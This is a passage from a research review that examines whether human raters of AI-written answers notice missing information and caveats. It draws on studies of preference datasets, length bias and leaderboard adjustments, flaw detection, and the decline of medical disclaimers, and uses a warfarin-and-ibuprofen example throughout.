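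Absolute ratings are less limited in this way, since a rater can give both answers a low score for the same omission. That information is lost if developers use the scores only to decide which answer won. Written comments can preserve it, as the note about baldness did, provided someone uses them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a protocol for comparing long research reports. Before reading, annotators write down what information the query calls for. They then read both reports in full and compare them side by side. This should help them notice gaps, but they submit only a choice and one to three sentences of explanation, and the explanation is used for quality control, not training. If both reports lack something the annotator had written down, the training data will not show it.

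### Preference data from 2025 and 2026

The Hosking and Xu studies tested models that are now several generations old. More recent studies use far larger datasets, and one of them, *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), estimates how much completeness counts. Its dataset contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers. For a sample of 5,074 pairs, the researchers scored both answers on nine qualities with automatic tools and used the differences in scores to predict which answer people had preferred.

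Completeness had the second-largest weight, 0.41, behind coherence at 0.59. Conciseness had a weight of 0.17 and factuality only 0.05. In this type of model, a one-point lead in completeness, on a scale from 1 to 5, multiplies an answer's odds of winning by e^0.41, or about 1.5. If two answers are otherwise equal, the one with that lead would win about 60 percent of the time. With a one-point lead in factuality instead, it would win about 51 percent of the time.

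This appears to be evidence against low weighting, since people seem to reward completeness well and accuracy hardly at all, but there are several reasons for caution. A language model scored completeness, using a prompt that was about 70 percent accurate on the benchmark Jahan and colleagues used to check it. It judged whether an answer addressed everything the question asked. By that definition the ibuprofen answer is complete, because the man asked what he could take, not about bleeding. The relevance score also had a weight of −0.31, although people presumably don't prefer irrelevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that verbose answers score well on relevance but then lose. Alternatively, the scores may overlap too much for the regression to separate their effects reliably.

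The sample also contains little about current models. About 70 percent of the pairs came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where Jahan and colleagues inferred preferences from users' votes. The voters were judging answers written by other people, and nobody had asked them to compare the two answers in a pair. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) found a similar preference in a dataset built from such votes, where answers with minimal detail and context tended to lose. That may be partly a preference for longer answers, and it does not show that readers noticed any particular missing fact.

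One of the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues studied covers models closer to current ones. It comes from LMArena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The researchers trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, rather than choosing in advance which qualities to test. They then had a language model describe each difference in words, and estimated how it changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

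Refusal again had a large effect on LMArena, where answers that refused the request were 31 percentage points less likely to win. Many of these refusals were the right response to a harmful request that the other answer complied with, so people preferred the less safe answer. Across the datasets, people consistently preferred answers that addressed the question directly.

Two of the differences involve omissions and caveats. In Community Alignment, answers that framed things optimistically and omitted criticism won 12 points more often. On Reddit, definitive answers without qualifications won 8 points more often. People may have liked the cheerful or confident tone without noticing or minding what was missing, and the method can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of omission. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In PRISM, where many conversations were about contentious subjects,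 answers that asserted definitive opinions won less often than neutral ones. On Reddit, answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms won more often.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured caution more directly in PRISM by counting phrases that express caution or a caveat. Among answers to the same prompt, having more of these phrases made almost no difference to the rating (an estimated 0.05 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 0.16). But the count does not distinguish vital warnings from routine disclaimers, so the average effect could be close to zero even if raters reward the warnings and penalize the disclaimers.

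Like the older results, these newer ones show that people strongly dislike refusals, and in Jahan and colleagues' sample accuracy again had little influence. It is still uncertain how much omissions count in ratings of current models' answers, because none of these regressions compared the answers with a list of what they needed to contain. A better test would score pairs of recent answers against such a list, count the false statements as well, and estimate how much each missing item and each false statement lowers the overall rating.

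Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, collected some of the data needed for such a test. Five experts, mostly computer scientists, ranked research reports by systems such as OpenAI's Deep Research and Perplexity according to personal preference. Experts also separately rated whether each report covered everything they had expected. The experts agreed on the overall rankings only 55 percent of the time. For individual reports, the rankings correlated at 0.25 with an automatic score that averaged coverage, relevance and two measures of citation quality. Where the experts agreed, the correlation was 0.36. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are best suited to ranking whole systems, and that anyone who wants to know about a single quality, such as coverage, has to ask raters about it explicitly.

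## Does a longer answer pass for a complete one?

A rater without a checklist must judge completeness from the text, and length is the easiest thing to see. Of the text features that Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured in the PRISM dataset, length had the strongest association with ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, and after adjusting for which model wrote them, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale. The figure for lists and headings was 1.93 points. The survey had no question about whether participants cared about length.

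People may prefer a longer answer because it contains more of what they need, or because they mistakenly think it does. Ratings alone rarely show which is the case.

### Long answers with errors against short correct ones

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) varied the length and accuracy of answers. They took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each. Some answers were correct, some had factual errors, and some had the spelling or grammar mistakes of a language learner. Each kind came in a long version of about 100 words and a short one of about 50. They then checked the answers and edited those that did not fit the description of their kind.

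In total, 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. Another 20 people, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 pairs. They had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but not necessarily training in the question's subject, so "graduates" describes them better.

The results are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses. The gap between two ratings gives the expected result:

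expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a tie counts as half a win. This is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. A 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 64 percent.

| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, short | 937 | 832 |

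The crowdworkers rated long answers with several major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which gives the answers with errors an expected score of about 58 percent against the short ones. One answer with errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered the crowdworkers' rating by 121 points, while adding about three major errors to a long one lowered it by 66. Halving the length lowered the graduates' rating by a similar amount, 133 points, but adding the errors lowered it by 270. The graduates' ratings are less certain, because 200 comparisons leave only about 33 for each kind of answer.

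Wu and Aji also asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, the crowdworkers hardly distinguished short answers with several major errors (955) from short correct answers (963). They gave long correct answers 1056, although the short correct answers had no factual errors either. The graduates also rated long correct answers (1180) as more accurate than short correct ones (1040). Length therefore seems to affect even ratings of accuracy, which has nothing to do with length, much as Hosking and colleagues suspected that a rater's general impression affects individual marks.

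The overall ratings are harder to interpret because Wu and Aji did not list what each answer needed to contain. The short answers may have left out useful advice, in which case the raters were right to mark them down, or they may have left out only padding. Wu and Aji also point out that level of detail was one of the judging criteria.

This is some evidence against the idea that raters give omissions little weight, because the crowdworkers marked answers down more for being short than for being false. But raters can easily see that one answer is half as long as another. They may still not notice that the warfarin warning is missing from an answer of normal length.

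### Ratings of coverage that follow length

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) tested whether asking raters directly about coverage solves this problem, using 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. Crowdworkers scored the summaries from 1 to 5 in three tasks. In the first, they saw only the summary and rated how good they found it. In the second, they also saw the article and judged whether the summary covered its important information. In the third, they compared the summary's content with that of a reference summary.

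Across the 12 systems, average coverage ratings made with the article closely tracked the average ratings people gave without it (correlation 0.93). Both rose with summary length (0.88 for coverage and 0.83 for the ratings without the article). When raters had a reference to compare with, ratings tended to fall with length (−0.55).

Liu and colleagues looked more closely at four raters who had each judged about 20 of the articles. A rater's coverage scores correlated at 0.40 on average with the scores the same person gave without the article, but at only 0.19 with other people's coverage scores. These raters seem to have been largely reporting how much they liked a summary, even though they were asked what it covered.

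As an alternative, Liu and colleagues developed a protocol based on atomic content units, which are short statements of a single fact. The researchers split each reference summary into these units, and crowdworkers marked whether the summary being rated contained each one. The score is the share of units present. Agreement between raters was about 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, compared with 0.22 for the coverage ratings.

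The near-zero correlation (−0.09) between the coverage ratings and the content-unit scores is weaker evidence against the ratings than it seems, because Liu and colleagues had adjusted the scores for length. They reduced the score of any summary longer than the reference, by an amount chosen so that the scores would not depend on length. Ratings that follow length closely would be very unlikely to correlate strongly with scores adjusted this way.

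In the averages that Liu and colleagues report for the 12 systems, the unadjusted share of units present correlates with length at about 0.76. The system with the longest summaries, at 78 words, included 44 percent of the units, and the one with the shortest, at 56 words, included 36 percent. So raters who favoured the longer summaries were, on average, favouring those with more of the reference's facts.

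Length doesn't explain all the ratings. In another comparison, summaries by GPT-3 and by an older system called BART had the same average length, 69.5 words. GPT-3's contained 27 percent of the units and BART's 37 percent, yet raters scored GPT-3 higher for coverage, 3.76 against 3.52. They also preferred GPT-3 when they had not seen the article, so its style may have made its summaries seem more complete. Or GPT-3 may have included important facts that the references left out. Raters gave the references an average of only 2.94 for coverage.

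### How leaderboards adjust for length

Public leaderboards rank language models by visitors' votes between pairs of answers, so a preference for length can change which model comes first. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment for Chatbot Arena, the site later called LMArena and now Arena. It adds the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry model as if length were another competitor:

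log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γz.

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and z is a normalized version of (L_A − L_B)/(L_A + L_B), where L is the length in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Dividing by the total makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates γ and all the strengths together, and the leaderboard ranks models by β alone. LMSYS added similar terms for headings, lists and bold type.

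Length mattered far more than formatting, with a coefficient of 0.249 compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the three kinds of formatting. If one unit of z is a standard deviation, as normalizing usually implies, an answer one unit longer than an equally strong rival wins about 56 percent of the time. Adjusting for length alone moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 15th, and adjusting for formatting as well moved it to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th with both adjustments.

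In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added emojis and emotional tone to the regression. The length coefficient was 0.238, almost unchanged and still by far the largest. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar preference for length among users of the company's own chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th place to 10th.

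Scale AI's users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. The company suggests that people may take the wait as a sign of a more thorough answer, though it acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. If the suggestion is right, an answer can seem thorough for reasons unrelated to its text.

Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Arena returned the search leaderboard to unadjusted scores by default in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena also began correcting for two other biases in some votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the developer whose model had answered earlier in the conversation.

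None of these coefficients shows that voters mistake length for completeness. Suppose voters care only about coverage, meaning how much of the needed information an answer contains, and give each unit of coverage a weight θ. If an answer one unit longer than its rival has, on average, k more units of coverage, a regression that includes length but not coverage will give length a coefficient of roughly θk, even though no voter cares about length. Voters who were impressed by length alone could produce the same coefficient.

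LMSYS notes that longer answers may also be better ones. LMArena is less careful when it explains votes on its search leaderboard. It says that users favour longer answers, then that more complete answers make users more confident, as if length and completeness were the same.

Adjusting for length can therefore take away credit that models deserve, if their longer answers win because they cover more. The adjustment also does not reveal omissions when the answers are equally long. If one answer contains the warfarin warning and the other has an equally long sentence about heat packs in its place, the length term z is zero and the adjustment has no effect.

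In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with factuality, since people don't always check facts before voting. Factuality covers only whether the claims in an answer are correct, so leaving out a warning doesn't lower an answer's factuality score.

### Length, specificity and coverage

Suppose the man who takes warfarin gets one of two answers about his sore back. A pharmacist has decided beforehand that a good answer needs four points: the bleeding risk with ibuprofen, a safer painkiller, when to tell the warfarin clinic about it, and when to see a doctor urgently. The first answer has 67 words:

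> Back pain is common and usually improves within a few weeks. Ibuprofen relieves muscle pain by reducing inflammation. Adults commonly take 200 to 400 milligrams at a time, and taking it with food is easier on the stomach. A heat pack can relax tight muscles, and gentle walking is usually better than staying in bed. If your legs feel weak or numb, you should see a doctor straight away.

The second has 40:

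> Avoid ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding with warfarin. Paracetamol is usually safer, but tell your warfarin clinic if you take it for more than a few days. If your legs feel weak or numb, see a doctor straight away.

The longer answer covers only one of the four points, while the shorter one covers them all. The longer answer gives a dose in milligrams and advice about food, but for a drug the man should avoid. A rater who judges by length or amount of detail will choose the worse answer.

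Something similar may happen with real medical answers. In the pairwise comparisons that *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analyses, the winning clinical answers were systematically longer than the losing ones, but preference was negatively associated with scores on the safety-critical criteria.

The crowdworkers who compared answers for WebGPT often preferred the shorter one. This is compatible with the leaderboard results, which describe an average tendency. If the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins 56 percent of the time, the shorter one still wins 44 percent. When both answers cover the main point, extra text may only make one of them harder to follow, and ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in the WebGPT comments that Xu and colleagues read.

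When two different models write the answers, raters may also prefer the longer one partly because it comes from a more capable model. In later turns of the PRISM conversations, participants rated two answers from the same model. Chen, Zheng and Zhu still found that longer answers got higher ratings, but the association was about a third as large as in the first turn.

### When length is a good guide

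Raters have a reasonable case for preferring longer answers, because shortening an answer usually removes things the reader needed. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured this by telling models that the user liked short answers and checking which critical and optional items they left out. The table shows the results for three of the five models.

| Model | Median words, without and with the preference | Critical items kept | Optional items kept |
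|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 478 → 84 | 88% → 70% | 45% → 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 530 → 152 | 96% → 89% | 61% → 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 258 → 144 | 94% → 87% | 57% → 41% |

All three models left out more critical items when they wrote shorter answers, and most of the increase came from the shorter length itself. A rater who knew only the lengths of two answers would therefore have good reason to guess that the longer one was more complete.

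Length is still a poor measure of how much is missing. DeepSeek's short answers had 71 percent fewer words than its full-length ones, but their coverage of critical items was only 7 percentage points lower, because the model mostly cut optional material. A rater going by length would think the short answers much less complete than they were. Even when they weren't asked to be brief, the three models left out between 4 and 12 percent of the critical items, and a rater could not have told this from the length of the answers.

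## Do raters find missing information when told to look for it?

A rater who judges completeness by length may never have looked for missing information. Some researchers have therefore given non-expert raters the source text and asked them what an answer leaves out, which makes gaps easier to find. For example, a rater who knows nothing about warfarin could still find the line about blood thinners in ibuprofen's package leaflet, and would only have to judge which of the leaflet's many other lines the answer also needed. Asking raters to name the missing information also helps to distinguish those who don't notice omissions from those who notice them but give them little weight.

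### Listing the missing sentences

Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected about 12,600 judgements of this type for *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*. They used 589 questions about 78 news articles, which averaged 36 sentences. Three OpenAI models answered the questions, and two experienced language annotators also answered some of them.

The researchers chose eight crowdworkers as raters from a group of 20 after four qualification rounds. Five raters judged each answer. They read the article, the question and the answer, and chose one of four labels, from "complete" to "missing all". They also listed the article sentences that the answer should have used, and explained their choice.

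| Who wrote the answer | Complete | Missing minor information | Missing major information | Missing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci, an early model without training to follow instructions | 33% | 10% | 7% | 50% |
| Text-davinci-003 | 77% | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 8% | 3% | 8% |
| People | 70% | 11% | 8% | 11% |
| All answers | 67% | 11% | 4% | 18% |

Nobody established how many answers were incomplete, so these figures are not detection rates. GPT-4 may have left out less than the people did, or its omissions may have been harder to spot. The people also answered only some of the questions.

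An independent judge read 630 of the crowdworkers' explanations and found 87 percent plausible. In some of the others, the crowdworker had written out the correct answer instead of a criticism, or had understood the question differently from the judge. A crowdworker can give a plausible explanation and still overlook missing information.

Raters seem to have agreed more closely on which sentences were missing for some questions than for others. Wadhwa and colleagues print five judgements for the question of why inflation was expected to remain high, and all five list the same sentence, about housing demand and tight quotas, as missing. For another question, "How long did it take to end?", no sentence appears on all five lists. One crowdworker remarked that the article gave no specific answer, which left little basis for deciding what a complete answer would contain. The comparison is rough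 because the five judgements for a question may concern different models' answers.

### What disagreement can show

Wadhwa and colleagues measured how consistently the crowdworkers separated complete answers from incomplete ones. They used Fleiss' kappa, which compares agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

P_o is the probability that two raters of the same answer agree. P_e is the probability that they would agree if each assigned labels at random in the overall proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

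Because 67 percent of the labels were "complete", two raters would agree by chance about 56 percent of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). The reported kappa of 0.328 means they actually agreed about 70 percent of the time. When one rater called an answer incomplete, a second rater agreed only about 55 percent of the time. More than half of the incomplete labels were "missing all", which should be the easiest type to recognise, so agreement about partial gaps was probably lower.

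If there were one correct standard of completeness, one of the two raters would be wrong in every disagreement, so with disagreement at 30 percent, at least 15 percent of the labels would be wrong. We can't tell from that minimum whether the errors were overlooked omissions or false alarms. The minimum also excludes any omission that all five raters overlooked, because kappa counts a shared mistake as agreement. If the raters had different standards, they could disagree even when none of them had missed anything.

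Wadhwa and colleagues favour this last explanation and regard much of the disagreement as genuinely subjective. In their main example, five crowdworkers disagreed about whether an answer lacked minor or major information. Some of them pointed out that the answer didn't say sherpas, the Himalayan mountain guides, might not return, and differed only in how serious they thought this omission was.

However, this example can't explain the low kappa. Disagreements between "missing minor" and "missing major" don't lower it, because both ratings count as incomplete. Kappa falls when one rater marks a gap and another marks none, and the raters' explanations are less useful in those cases. Raters who chose "complete" rarely wrote anything detailed, so it is unclear whether they overlooked the missing sentence or read it and decided the answer didn't need it. Some raters were also much more lenient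 than others. On one model's answers to one set of questions, one crowdworker chose "complete" 69 percent of the time and another 43 percent.

A further test shows that people weigh omissions differently even when they all know about them. Wadhwa and colleagues gave three people they call experts 145 of the crowdworkers' judgements, including the explanations and lists of missing sentences. The three scored each judgement from 0 to 100 using the same rules. When the crowdworker had chosen "missing major", pairs of experts differed by 13 to 22 points on average. For "missing minor", where the rules limited deductions to 5 to 30 points, they differed by 4 to 6 points.

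The researchers then had GPT-4 convert the crowdworkers' judgements in the same way, and the correlation between raters fell only from 0.33 to 0.32. But the conversion left "complete" and "missing all" unchanged, and those made up 85 percent of the labels, so it could not correct disagreements in which one rater saw a gap and another reported none. The result is therefore only weak evidence that differences in how people use the labels had little to do with the disagreement.

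### Flaws that raters had to find

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether raters could find flaws planted in summaries of one aspect of a longer text, such as the setting of a story. Contractors working for OpenAI wrote an honest summary, then a misleading one, and recorded the flaw they had planted. Their instructions asked for a mix of false statements that were hard to check and omissions of important details that were easy to overlook.

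Other contractors had the full text and listed as many flaws in a summary as they could. They had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover every possible criticism in at least nine cases out of ten, and to read only as much of the text as they needed.

Raters found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. When they also saw eight criticisms written by a language model, they found it 45 percent of the time. Raters can evidently miss most planted flaws even when they have the source and know to look for them. The 27 percent figure is probably lower than it would be for ordinary summaries, because the writers chose flaws meant to escape notice.

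This is evidence that raters miss many flaws, but not that they miss omissions more often than false statements, since Saunders and colleagues don't report the two separately. Most of the criticisms written by the model were about gaps in coverage. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom was in the video game *Minecraft*. With the model's help, raters reported more flaws of every type, and coverage criticisms increased the most.

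This suggests unaided raters left many omissions unreported, though most of the extra flaws were minor. It doesn't show that they were worse at finding omissions than at finding false statements. Raters took most of their criticisms from the model's suggestions, so a model that mainly suggested missing content would produce this pattern even if unaided raters had overlooked both equally often.

Raters might also have accepted bad suggestions. To check this, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge the raters' criticisms. The writers considered 73 percent of the criticisms valid when raters had worked alone and 71 percent when raters had help. These figures don't give a false-alarm rate, because all of the summaries were flawed.

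In the same experiment, unaided raters found something to criticise in 54 percent of model-written summaries and rated the summaries 5.6 out of 7 on average. Raters with help criticised 78 percent and gave an average rating of 4.9. Raters who knew about more flaws gave lower ratings, as we would expect if the unaided raters had overlooked flaws they would have minded.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret. If it came entirely from the extra 24 percent of summaries, each of those would have lost about three points, which is a lot for mostly minor flaws. Some of the drop probably came from summaries in which raters found several flaws instead of one. Reading a list of eight criticisms may also have made raters more critical.

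### Missing information as a separate type of error

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers mark missing information separately from other errors. The workers judged short answers that a small language model had written from Wikipedia passages. They first marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases and incorrect or unverifiable statements. They then decided whether the answer as a whole was incomplete and, if so, marked the sentences in the passages that contained the missing information.

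The raters called 75 percent of the answers incomplete. Of the sentences they marked as missing, 31 percent contained an answer to the question itself, 42 percent contained major supporting information, and 27 percent contained minor supporting information.

Two workers judged each of 300 answers and agreed 85 percent of the time on whether it was complete. If 75 percent of these answers were also labelled incomplete, chance agreement would be about 63 percent and kappa would be about 0.6, nearly twice the value in the Wadhwa study.

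The workers agreed 92 percent of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, more often than they agreed on completeness. But an answer can have several sentences, and workers can disagree on each one. If two workers agree on each sentence 92 percent of the time, independently, they will agree on both sentences of a two-sentence answer about 85 percent of the time, the same rate as for completeness. The figures therefore give little reason to think that workers judged missing information less consistently than false statements.

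These workers had advantages that most raters lack. The researchers selected the 15 workers after reviewing about 70 entries to a qualification task, and kept monitoring their work. The workers also saw a reference answer written by a person, which worked much like a checklist. Wu and colleagues included it so that everyone would interpret the question in the same way, and they say the method shouldn't need it in practice.

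The reference answers also set a standard that an ordinary reader might not share. Asked when the Rams, an American football team, went to St Louis, ChatGPT replied that they moved in 1995 and kept the St Louis name until 2015. The researchers use this reply to illustrate answers that are accurate but lack supporting information. A person who only wanted the date would probably call it complete. Workers who follow the same reference can therefore agree on a label that the user wouldn't choose.

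### Deletions in single sentences

Studies of text simplification provide some evidence against asymmetry. Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, showed crowdworkers an original sentence beside a simpler version. Three workers who had passed a test on ten sentence pairs graded how much information the simpler version had deleted, inserted or changed.

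The raters agreed most about deletions. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.64 for deletions, 0.43 for insertions and 0.20 for changes. *Dancing Between Success and Failure* (2023) reports a similar difference among six trained undergraduates, who marked the individual words that a simplification had removed or added. Their alpha was 0.75 for deletions that lost information and 0.45 for insertions that added information.

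Higher agreement doesn't prove that raters detected more, and alpha can be low simply because one label is much more common than the others. In Devaraj and colleagues' data, more than 90 percent of the sentences in one set had no significant insertion or change. Serious deletions were also conspicuous, since in the other set they left sentences about half as long as the originals on average.

Still, the workers could catch an omission that barely affected the length. One original sentence from a licence let people add short texts to the cover list "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simpler version dropped those four words, so it seemed to let people add them to the unmodified document too. At least two of the three workers graded this as a deletion that failed to preserve the main idea.

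These workers had almost no searching to do because they could compare two sentences phrase by phrase, whereas the raters in the Wadhwa study had to decide which of about 36 sentences an answer needed. People may therefore be quite good at recognising an omission when the missing information is directly in front of them, and much worse when they have to look for it in a long text.

### Ordinary raters and readers

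Most of the crowdworkers in these studies had passed a qualification test. Raters who haven't taken one can do badly even on obviously false statements. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had 124 crowdworkers compare short AI-written hotel highlights with the full descriptions. Each worker's ten examples included two attention checks, one of which listed views of the Hudson River for a hotel in Dubai.

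Only 24 percent of the workers passed, although passing earned them a bonus. Specialists from the company examined 60 of the passages that workers had marked as errors and found no error in 32. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked correct statements as false when they couldn't quickly find them in a longer description.

A source text is also of limited use to someone who can't understand it. Experts in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) had a related concern that users who ask an AI about a research paper wouldn't know an important section was missing from the answer unless they had read the paper closely.

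In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, 116 of 118 patients were satisfied with the level of detail in the summaries, but only 31 felt confident that they understood the original radiology reports, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the summaries were complete. Patients may also have trouble spotting false statements. In *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging*, radiologists and patient readers could comment on simplified scan reports, and radiologists made all 28 comments about factual errors.

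Readers seem to appreciate being told what is missing. *DiSCo making absence visible in intelligent summarization interfaces* (2026) tested summaries of holiday accommodation that pointed out when an expected feature was absent. People rated them as more detailed and more useful for making a decision than ordinary AI summaries, though slightly harder to read. This is some evidence against the idea that people give little weight to omissions, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed the gaps unaided.

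No published study seems to have measured how many planted omissions non-experts find when omissions are tested on their own. The human detection rates that Fox and colleagues collected in August 2026 all come from clinicians. Reiter (2026), in *dont ignore omissions*, quotes a 2025 paper by Oukelman and colleagues, which says that existing datasets for research on medical text mostly cover invented or incorrect information rather than omissions.

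Existing data might be enough for a first estimate. Saunders and colleagues published their misleading summaries along with the planted flaws and the raters' criticisms. Someone could sort the flaws into omissions and false statements, match them for importance, and compare how often unaided raters found each kind. The honest summaries by the same writers could provide a rough false-alarm rate, once someone had checked which of them were complete.

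## Do raters notice that a needed caveat is absent?

Missing caveats may be especially easy to overlook, because users seldom ask for caveats. A rater who compares the ibuprofen answer with the man's question will notice if the answer names no painkiller, but may not notice if it omits the risk of bleeding, because the question doesn't ask about that.

### Four kinds of caveat

The word "caveat" covers at least four things. A safety warning describes a possible harm, such as bleeding when someone takes ibuprofen with warfarin. An exception identifies people or cases the advice doesn't suit, such as women in late pregnancy, who should not take ibuprofen. A limit on the evidence describes how far a finding applies, for example that a trial lasted 26 weeks and included only young people. A statement of uncertainty says that the answer may be wrong, or that nobody knows.

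Some missing caveats are harder to notice than others. When an answer leaves out an exception or limit, a sentence becomes too broad ("adults can take ibuprofen"), and a rater who checks that sentence may catch the problem. But when a safety warning is missing, every remaining sentence can still be true, so checking them may not reveal the omission. Only a rater who knows that a matter is uncertain can notice that an answer fails to mention the uncertainty.

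Boilerplate disclaimers differ from all four. "I am an AI and cannot give medical advice" fits any medical answer, so it gives the man no information about warfarin. Raters may reasonably dislike reading it repeatedly.

### Disliking a caveat or not missing it

Much of the research on caveats is about how people react when one is present. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), nobody relied on an answer that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", while 64 percent relied on "I believe it's" and 96 percent on "I am certain it's". A newer experiment on medical chatbots, *But it sounded confident*, found that wording had a much weaker effect. Participants tended to think the chatbot was confident whether its tone was confident or tentative, and their trust depended most on how accurate the advice was. A hedge is meant to make people rely less on an answer, so lower reliance doesn't necessarily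 mean they dislike the hedge.

None of this shows whether people notice that a caveat is absent. Raters' dislike of caveats also makes overall ratings even harder to interpret than they are for other omissions. Suppose raters take off 0.5 points on average because they dislike a needed caveat, and researchers then delete it. If a quarter of raters notice and take off 2 points each for its absence, the mean rating does not change. If the mean rating goes up, raters disliked the caveat, but some may still have noticed its absence.

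### Models that leave caveats out

Two studies from 2025 show that language models often leave out limits and disclaimers. For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: applying it to a whole category of people instead of a specified group, changing it from past to present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

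One abstract reported that two weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The language model LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of the three types. The table shows how many of the summaries did.

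| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

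Some of these changes would matter little to a reader. For example, one model changed a finding that coffee "did not result in" more extra heartbeats to say that it "does not significantly increase" them, which counted as broadening. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether conclusions went beyond the original text, not whether the broader conclusions were justified. The models they tested date from March 2025 or earlier.

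Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked 17 language models 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted the answers that included a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. These disclaimers appeared in 26.3 percent of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022. The share was 12.4 percent for models from 2023, 7.5 percent for those from 2024 and 0.97 percent for those from 2025.

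The decline was in boilerplate disclaimers, and needed warnings may not have disappeared with them. Sharma and colleagues deliberately did not count advice to see a doctor, which may still be common. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of models' mental health advice, most answers told the user to consult a professional. The decline also varied by subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health but only 0.3 percent of those about medication safety and drug interactions, so they could hardly become rarer on questions like the one about ibuprofen.

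Neither study measured raters. Their findings suggest that raters will often see texts that lack a limitation or a disclaimer, but not how often raters notice the omission.

### The same text with and without its limitations

The closest experiments come from science writing, where researchers have compared readers' responses to two versions of one text. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (2014), Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues tested 300 clinicians who had published clinical trials. Each read one abstract that favoured a treatment, and half saw a version with a limitations section of about 27 words. One of these sections stated that the studies were small, none was blinded, and two had closed early.

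The limitations section made almost no difference to the clinicians' confidence in the results. On a scale from 0 to 10, their confidence averaged 4.4 with the section and 4.6 without it (95 percent interval for the difference: −0.4 to 0.7). The clinicians who saw no limitations did not rate the review as less rigorous either.

This result may mean that the clinicians paid little attention to the limitations when they saw them, or that they assumed such weaknesses anyway. The second explanation would fit their low confidence in both versions, and Yavchitz and colleagues favour it because many of the clinicians had experience with systematic reviews. If they are right, an expert can allow for a missing caveat without mentioning its absence, and the rating will not show that the expert did so.

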